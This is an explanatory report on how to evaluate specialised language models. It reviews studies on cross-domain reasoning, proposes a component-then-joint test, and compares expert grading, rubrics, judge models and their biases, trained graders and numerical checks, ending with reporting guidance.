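Bouras (2026), in *CrossTrace*, used cosine similarity to score research hypotheses. The data set contains 1,389 outlines of how a paper argues from earlier work to a new hypothesis. Of these, 518 come from biomedicine, 605 from AI research and 266 from papers that apply computational methods to biological or clinical problems. Bouras fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on these outlines and similar ones from computer science. Given the state of knowledge before a paper appeared, the model had to write a hypothesis and a "spark", which is the core insight in four to six words. Bouras compared both with the original paper's versions, using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and had two judge models rate the output:

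| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the hypothesis | 0.680 | 0.772 |
| Cosine similarity of the spark | 0.221 | 0.620 |
| Rating by GPT-4o (0 to 1) | 0.828 | 0.968 |
| Rating by Claude Opus 4.5 (0 to 1) | 0.716 | 0.888 |

The model improved according to both the similarity scores and the judges, but all 50 test cases came from computer science, so the gains can't show that it got better at combining fields. The paper also doesn't break down similarity by field. Part of the rise in similarity comes from format. Before fine-tuning, the model never followed the required layout, and a loose paragraph is unlikely to match a five-word insight.

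Human ratings of the cross-domain hypotheses disagree. Bouras rated 30 outputs from a version of the model whose hypotheses had almost the same cosine similarity on those 50 cases (0.767). The cross-domain outputs averaged 2.50 out of 5, well below AI research (3.08) and biomedicine (3.45). Three independent experts, who didn't know how Bouras had trained the model, then rated 15 outputs. They gave the cross-domain ones 3.67, slightly above AI research (3.53) and below biomedicine (4.33). Neither result is reliable, because one sample had only six cross-domain outputs and the other had five. Nobody rated outputs from before the fine-tuning, so there is no human evidence that the rise in cosine similarity meant better hypotheses.

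Reading the outputs was more informative than averaging the ratings. In some outputs, the model had replaced the paper's mechanism with a different but plausible one. Bouras calls this "mechanism substitution" and found it more often in the cross-domain and AI outputs than in the biomedical ones. A different mechanism might turn out to be right in a new hypothesis, but when the question has a known explanation, substituting another is a cross-domain failure that leaves most of the answer's vocabulary unchanged.

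### Is there a special weakness across fields?

The newest models also score lower on questions that span disciplines, but it isn't clear that spanning disciplines makes the questions harder. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. Average accuracy was 38.6% on the 602 questions within one discipline and 32.0% on the 514 that spanned more than one.

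Han and colleagues also labelled each question with the narrower sub-fields it draws on, such as genetics or polymer chemistry. Accuracy was almost the same with one label (39.5%) as with two (39.3%). It fell to 32.7% with three labels and 30.5% with four, then rose to 42.1% with five, though only nine questions had that many. If combining areas of knowledge were hard in itself, accuracy should also fall between one label and two. However, two sub-fields often belong to the same discipline and may be easy to combine, which weakens this argument.

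Questions with many labels could be harder for other reasons. Most of these questions depend on an image, such as a spectrum or a microscope picture, and misreading the image was the most common main cause of error in the typical model. A question that crosses disciplines may have more images to read. Han and colleagues make no causal claim and say that the number of labels doesn't isolate difficulty.

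The strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, made a different mix of mistakes. Misread images caused 19% of its errors, and the largest category, at 30%, was failure to fit separate observations into one consistent conclusion. Each wrong answer has one main cause, so when a model reads images better, errors at later steps make up a larger share of its total even if its reasoning is no worse. But even this model has trouble combining evidence.

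The study also included four models specialised in science, which averaged 25.0%, against 37.3% for the general models. A science-specialised model therefore won't necessarily do well on questions like these. The result doesn't show that specialisation does harm, because all four models belong to the same Intern series and also differ from the general models in size and training.

*NatureBench* (2026) provides weaker evidence of a gap. In its tasks, coding agents try to match the best published result from a scientific paper. On average, ten agents succeeded on 33.1% of the 75 tasks within one discipline and 28.0% of the 15 that crossed disciplines. On 15 tasks, that difference is less than one task per agent. Eight of the ten agents did worse on the cross-discipline tasks, but all ten attempted the same 15, so two or three unusually hard tasks could have lowered every agent's score.

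Errors within a single field can look much like failures to reason across fields. *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on science Olympiad problems, includes a biology item with five true-or-false statements about one set of experiments. Six leading models averaged 2.83 out of 5. A model could explain each statement plausibly, but one wrong interpretation made its answers inconsistent with the data. The paper attributes the remaining biology errors less to missing facts than to problems such as inconsistency across statements and careless reading of the experimental set-up.

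Models are getting much better at chaining facts they know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test in which models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% of the two-step questions and 7% of the three-step ones, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%.

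In September 2026, Subramani tried 24 prompts on two later OpenAI models, again without written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could chain roughly two or three facts, and GPT-6 Astra four or five. To answer one prompt, a model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. The test was informal. Its puzzles also state which facts to chain, whereas a scientific question often leaves the model to work out which fact from the other field is relevant.

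There is good evidence that models fail to combine facts, and some evidence that they do worse on questions that cross disciplines. But none of these studies checked whether a model knew every fact that a cross-domain question required, which an evaluator needs to do.

### The component-then-joint test

The test asks about each fact alone and then asks the question that joins them:

1. With a specialist from each field, write the joint question and state the linking claim in one sentence. For the clinic, it could be "Because the water boils at a lower temperature, it kills bacteria more slowly, so the treatment has to last longer."
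2. Write a separate question for each component fact, such as "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?" and "Do bacteria die faster in water at 90 °C or at 100 °C?"
3. Ask every question several times, each time in a new conversation. If the component questions come first in the same conversation, they tell the model which facts to combine.
4. Grade the component answers. In the joint answer, grade the linking claim separately from everything else.
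5. Take the joint questions whose components the model answered correctly, and report how many of them it failed.

Grading the linking claim separately prevents a mostly correct answer from passing. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that even large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced reasoning chains that had the right number of steps but were only partly correct. If the expert has already split the reference answer into claims, the linking claim should be one of the essential ones.

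The choice of denominator in the last step matters. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* defines the "compositionality gap" as the share of examples with correct components and a wrong joint answer. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) instead considers only the cases in which the model answered both components correctly, and reports how often the joint answer was right. In this invented example, two models answer the same 30 joint questions:

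| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with all components correct | 20 | 8 |
| Of these, joint answer wrong | 6 | 4 |
| Failures as a share of all 30 questions | 20% | 13% |
| **Failures as a share of questions with all components correct** | **30%** | **50%** |

Model D seems better at combining facts if we divide by all 30 questions, but only because it knew too few facts to have many chances to fail. The last row corrects for this, but should always appear with the counts because small samples make it imprecise. For Model C, the 95% interval around 30% runs from about 15% to 52%. The two models' percentages also come from different sets of questions, so a direct comparison should use only the questions where both models got all the components right.

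#### Ruling out shortcuts

A model can sometimes answer the joint question without combining anything. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might guess the answer, the United States, simply because her name often appears near the country's. The researchers removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

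The clinic question has this weakness because advice to boil water for longer at high altitude is widely available. A model could answer by repeating that advice without using the physics. The evaluator can prevent this by changing the situation so that the familiar answer is wrong. For instance, in a chamber at twice normal air pressure, water boils at about 120 °C and the bacteria die faster.

Some joint questions can be answered with only one of their components. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) showed that a single passage can be enough to answer a question that seems to combine facts. To check for this, a specialist in each field can try to answer the joint question without the other field's fact. If either succeeds, the question needs rewriting.

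#### Finding the cause of a failure

When a model answers the component questions correctly but fails the joint question, the evaluator can ask the joint question again with the component facts in the prompt. If the model succeeds, it probably failed to recall one of the facts the first time, and a retrieval system that supplies both might help. If it still fails, supplying more documents is unlikely to solve the problem.

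To find out whether the boundary between fields matters, the evaluator needs matched questions within one field, similar to the pairs that Abdaljalil and colleagues wrote. Each should have the same number of facts and kind of link as the cross-domain question. If a model fails 30% of the cross-domain questions and 28% of the matched ones, with all components correct in both cases, it has a general problem with combining facts. A failure rate of 10% on the matched questions would point to the boundary instead, if the samples are large enough.

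The comparison should separate question formats, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer but not an explanation. *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026), which describes a specialised climate model, plots performance against the number of disciplines separately for true-or-false, multiple-choice, open and reasoning questions.

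## Adding tests of correctness and reporting the result

The component-then-joint test needs a grader that can recognise a wrong linking claim, and a similarity score usually can't. Several other tests check correctness more directly. The costs below are rough estimates for grading 4,000 paragraphs, assuming that an expert needs five minutes for each:

| Test | Cost | Catches | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
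| Blind expert rating | 330 hours | Any error the expert can recognise, including unexpected ones | Errors outside the expert's specialty |
| Rubric of claims | Time to write the claims, plus an expert or judge model to mark them | Missing essential claims | False statements that the model adds |
| Judge model with the reference answer | $10 to $35 | Contradictions of the reference | Errors in well-written answers, especially on points the reference doesn't cover |
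| Small trained grader | 15 minutes on a laptop, after training | Wrong final answers, however the model formats them | Errors unlike those in its training data |
| Entailment classifier | About an hour on a laptop | Direct contradictions, such as a missing "not" | Errors that only a specialist would notice |
| Number and unit check | Seconds, after someone writes the rules | Wrong values and units | Everything else |

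### Blind expert rating

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues tested six AI literature assistants on 67 questions about cuprates, copper-based materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. A panel of 12 experts wrote the questions. Four assistants searched the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a retrieval system that the team built, answered from a collection of 1,726 experimental papers. Nine experts then graded the text of the answers blind, giving 2 (good), 1 (OK) or 0 (bad) for balance, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence.

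NotebookLM scored higher than the web-based assistants for balance, completeness and evidence, and slightly higher for brevity. The team had told it to summarise the major competing views, which may partly explain its lead for balance.

The experts found errors that would hardly affect a similarity score. Some answers cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in certain cuprates but omitted later papers in the collection that had revised the conclusion. Others supported a reasonable statement with a reference to an unrelated material. For one question, the experts expected ten lines of evidence, but the best answers gave only a few. The assistants tended to miss relevant papers that didn't use the question's terms.

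None of the four scales measures accuracy directly, so a team that borrows this rubric should add one that does. The larger problem is the amount of labour the grading takes. Guo and colleagues collected the answers in December 2024, and newer models had appeared by the time they published the results. They acknowledge that such grading doesn't scale to other fields or even to newer models, so most teams can only use it on a sample.

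### Rubrics of claims

A rubric makes the grader look for each required claim separately, so good writing elsewhere can't make up for a missing claim. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had clinicians write five difficult cases with ideal answers. They split these answers into 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each case, and an expert marked every criterion as met or not met.

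The models met all the criteria for style but only 28% to 42% of those for reasoning. In one case, a patient was taking three drugs that together can injure the kidneys. Injured kidneys clear salicylates (the drug family that includes aspirin) more slowly, which made the patient's salicylate poisoning worse. No model connected the drug combination to the kidney injury and then to the slower clearance.

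The critical criteria need their own row in the results, because every model failed the same 55 of the 108. Ismail and colleagues emphasise that the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria and only 32% to 42% of the critical ones, but this doesn't show that performance falls steadily as importance rises. There were only ten trivial criteria, and the models did about as badly on criteria of weight 3 and 4 as on the critical ones.

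The three models also marked all 552 combinations of criterion and answer. GPT agreed with the expert on 92.8% of them, Gemini on 93.7% and Claude on 94.6%. The expert had marked 62% as not met, so always choosing "not met" would have produced 62% agreement. If the models marked criteria as met about as often as the expert did, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.85 to 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

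The agreement is very good, but the method may have inflated it. When at least two judges disagreed with the expert, the clinician reviewed the mark and could change it. If the published percentages use the final marks, every change in the judges' favour raised them. A team that validates a judge this way should calculate agreement from the expert's original marks.

### Judge models and the reference answer

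A judge model can also give the whole answer a single mark. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, compared judge models with similarity measures on 25 questions about rare disorders of the lymphatic system. Seven models answered each question, and three specialist physicians rated the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians rated GPT-4's answers highest, at 4.77 on average, so the researchers used those as the reference answers. They then correlated each automatic score with the physicians' ratings of the other 150 answers:

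| Grader | Correlation with reference | Correlation without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 | – |
| Word-overlap measures | 0.24 to 0.36 | – |

The paper's text gives a slightly lower figure, 0.66, for the two GPT judges without a reference. Every judge that had a reference did better than every similarity measure. The weaker judges mostly gained more from the reference than the GPT models did.

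The result may not transfer fully to expert-written references, because GPT-4 wrote the ones in this study. Zhao and colleagues also tested BERTScore rather than the cosine similarity between whole answers. BERTScore was better at ranking models than at grading single answers. Its rounded averages differed for 12 of the 15 pairs of models and matched the physicians' order for 10 of those 12. GPT-4o's marks put all six models in the physicians' order.

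GPT-4 and GPT-4o each took less than two seconds to grade an answer, at a cost of 0.8 and 0.2 cents respectively. When the researchers repeated the grading 50 times, the marks hardly changed, except for one answer about hereditary risk, which GPT-4o gave the top mark in 52% of runs and the lowest in 34%. The physicians had given it full marks. GPT-4 had written that answer, so GPT-4o may have been comparing the reference with itself.

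The GPT-4 judge gave high marks to some well-organised answers that were wrong about how a disease arises or is inherited, and it marked down cautious wording that the physicians accepted. The first kind of error is more worrying for a specialised model, which may have learned its field's style but not its content.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which part of the grading instructions matters most by having six inexpensive judge set-ups grade answers to Taiwanese exam questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer left the judges' consistency unchanged, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answer as well reduced it to 0.63 and raised the marks. With the full instructions, more expensive judges were no more consistent than cheap ones. No human marked these answers, so the study shows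 that the judges agree with each other, not that their marks are correct. Still, it supports spending on good reference answers before paying for a better judge.

A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade against whatever reference they had. On science questions, the share of GPT-4o's verdicts that followed the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the wrong reference was chosen at random, and to 77.1% when it was plausible. GPT-5's share fell only to 95.3% and 98.1%, so newer judges may be much less prone to this.

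A judge that ignores a mistaken reference can be an advantage, but in a specialised field the expert may be right and the judge's general knowledge out of date. The evaluator can check for this by including several questions whose reference answers correct a common belief, then reading the judge's verdicts on them.

### Biases in judge models

Language models used as judges tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer answers also ranked higher, by about 1.3 positions for each doubling of length.

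All the judges ranked the same answers, so a judge having written a better answer can't explain its bias. But the physicians' review is still incomplete, so we don't know which judges were more accurate. The judges also had no reference answers. When Lin supplied official answers and marking criteria, the judges didn't favour their own model family or longer answers, although that study had only one model from each of two families.

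Precise criteria don't always stop a judge model from favouring its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that software can check, such as whether a program passes a test. Most judges were more likely to pass their own failing programs than those of unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was 20 to 1, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

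The judge should therefore come from a different family than the specialised model and the general models in the comparison. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judges can also favour models trained on text the judges produced. If a team used GPT to write its fine-tuning examples, a GPT judge is a poor choice even if the specialised model is built on Llama.

Agreement among several judges is not enough to validate them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the rubric criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but not detectably more with human experts. On two other datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The experiment's 129,770 requests cost $237, about 0.2 cents each, so running several judges is affordable even if it can't replace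 expert grades.

The rubric's wording can influence verdicts in other ways. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier given only the rubric text predicted judges' verdicts better than chance. This is partly to be expected, since answers are more likely to fail demanding criteria. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that rewording or reordering a rubric shifted the scores of some judging methods much more than others. In the rare-disease study, the two GPT judges' correlations with physicians stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 across four prompts when they had a reference, while the smaller judges' correlations varied more.

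An evaluator can test a judge prompt before using it by adding typos and line breaks and swapping in synonyms that leave the meaning unchanged, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) suggests. If the marks change noticeably, the prompt needs revising. The graded sample used to validate the judge should also contain plenty of wrong answers because, according to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges are often better at recognising right answers than wrong ones.

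Finally, judges differ in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which covers essay scoring, reports offsets of 23 to 189 points out of 1,000, depending on the judge. It recommends keeping the judge's version fixed and never mixing scores from different versions without recalibrating them. Otherwise, a team could mistake a more lenient judge for a better specialised model.

### Trained graders, entailment and number checks

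Developers can train a small encoder to grade answers instead of using it to measure similarity. The encoder reads the question, the reference and the model answer together and, after training on labelled examples, outputs the probability that the answer is correct. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader with 210 million parameters, trained on about a million examples that a larger language model had labelled. Human evaluators agreed with 97.5% of the 3,212 labels they checked.

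The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the larger model's labels. The pattern-matching method extracts the text after "Final answer:" and compares it with the reference by fixed rules:

| Task | Pattern matching | Trained grader |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

The trained grader did about as well as judge models up to 70 times its size, and took about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. BLEURT, a metric trained on human similarity ratings, graded only 26% of answers to a set of school mathematics problems correctly with a pass mark of 0.5, and probably rejected almost all of them. The difference in training therefore matters more than the shared use of an encoder.

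The tests covered English questions with clearly right or wrong answers, so the grader may do worse on a 300-word explanation of a plasma instability. A team could train its own version, which took only two GPU hours with the smallest training set that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried. But that set had 100,000 examples, and no group of experts will label that many paragraphs. A judge model would have to label most of them, and the grader would then learn the judge's mistakes.

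An entailment classifier, like the one in the Reddit study, needs no such training set. The evaluator uses it to check the model's answer against one claim from the reference at a time. If the claim is "Growth stops once all the surface sites have reacted" and the model answers that growth continues, the classifier should return "contradiction". A "neutral" verdict is harder to interpret, because the model may have left out the claim or worded it in a way the classifier didn't recognise. It therefore makes sense to send contradictions to an expert and not to count "neutral" as wrong. The evaluator can use the sentences from the matched-pair test to check whether the classifier handles the field's vocabulary.

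For numerical questions, a short program can extract the value and unit from the model's answer, convert the unit and compare the result with the reference. If the reference is 0.1 nanometres, the program accepts "1 ångström" and rejects "0.1 micrometres". The expert has to set the tolerance, since an answer of 0.11 may be acceptable for a growth rate but not for a physical constant.

Extracting the right number is the hard part, especially from a paragraph that contains several. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told every model to end its answer with "Final answer:" and the result, but Llama 3 70B did not follow this format in over 60% of its mathematics answers, so pattern matching underestimated its accuracy by 30 percentage points. The evaluator should count unreadable answers separately and pass them to a judge model or a person.

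### Where similarity is still useful

*Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) argues that these metrics are not useful for most AI applications. It recommends instead reading the system's errors and writing a pass-or-fail test for each important kind. In its example, an assistant for estate agents suggests viewings that aren't available, an error that a simple program can detect but a similarity score can't. However, as mentioned earlier, OpenAI recommends similarity graders for open questions with expert reference answers.

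The estate agent's assistant has no expert answers to compare with, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement. The astronomy and hepatitis C results are more relevant, and they support the critics when the goal is to measure correctness. Even hamel.dev accepts similarity for search and for measuring how varied a system's outputs are, where the user wants to know how similar texts are. The same is true of a few tasks in testing a specialised model.

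One use of embedding similarity is finding what changed after a model update. The evaluator compares the new version's answer to each question with the old version's answer and reads the least similar pairs first. Comparing two samples from the old version shows how much answers vary without an update. This method won't reliably find a reversed claim, but it quickly finds answers that have become much shorter, switched to a different explanation or turned into refusals.

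Similarity can also help experts decide which answers to read. An answer very close to the reference that fails the judge's test may be a near-copy with a serious error. An answer far from the reference that passes may be a valid alternative, or the judge may have made a mistake. Experts learn more from these answers than from those on which both tests agree. They still need to grade a separate random sample to estimate how common errors are, because answers chosen for being suspicious aren't representative.

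The easiest use of similarity scores is to flag answers that are closer to another question's reference answer than to their own. These answers are often off topic, perhaps because the retrieval system supplied the wrong documents or the software mixed up two questions. If the test set contains near-duplicate questions, the evaluator should group them first, or good answers will trigger the flag too.

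### What to report

A team with 200 questions could run number checks where they apply, use a judge from an unrelated family to mark the essential claims in every answer, and have two experts grade all the models' answers to 50 randomly chosen questions. If it also publishes a similarity score, readers need the following details to interpret it:

- **Encoder:** its name and exact version, any prefix or pooling setting, and precisely which text it received.
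- **Input limit:** the limit in tokens, how many answers exceeded it and how the team handled them.
- **Questions and references:** how many there are, who wrote them, and whether the writers' own papers were in the model's training data or document collection.
- **Baseline:** each model's mismatched-pair baseline next to its raw score.
- **Results by type:** separate results for factual, procedural, causal and cross-domain questions, with the number of questions, refusals and unreadable answers in each group.
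- **Answer length:** the median for each model.
- **Intervals:** the average paired difference between models with a 95% interval, and the number of comparisons the team made.
- **Validation sample:** how many answers experts graded, how the team chose them, how well the experts agreed, and the item-level and model-level correlations with the score.
- **Judge model:** its version and prompt, whether it saw the reference, its relation to the models under test and its agreement with the experts.

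The team should also publish the questions, answers and grades where confidentiality allows, apart from any questions it is keeping private for future tests.

The wording of the conclusion matters as much as these details. The claims in the first column are reasonable if the paired difference is clearly above zero and length doesn't explain it. Those in the second need the evidence in the third:

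| The score can support | The score can't support | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "After training, the model's answers were closer to our experts' answers." | "After training, the model was more accurate." | Blind expert grades, or a judge validated against them |
| "Retrieval moved the answers towards the references." | "Retrieval improved the model's reasoning." | Grades for the essential and linking claims |
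| "The small model's answers resembled the references more than the large model's did." | "The small model knows more about the field." | Correctness on the same questions, with the same documents available to both |
| "Scores on cross-domain questions didn't fall." | "The model can combine knowledge from different fields." | The component-then-joint test |
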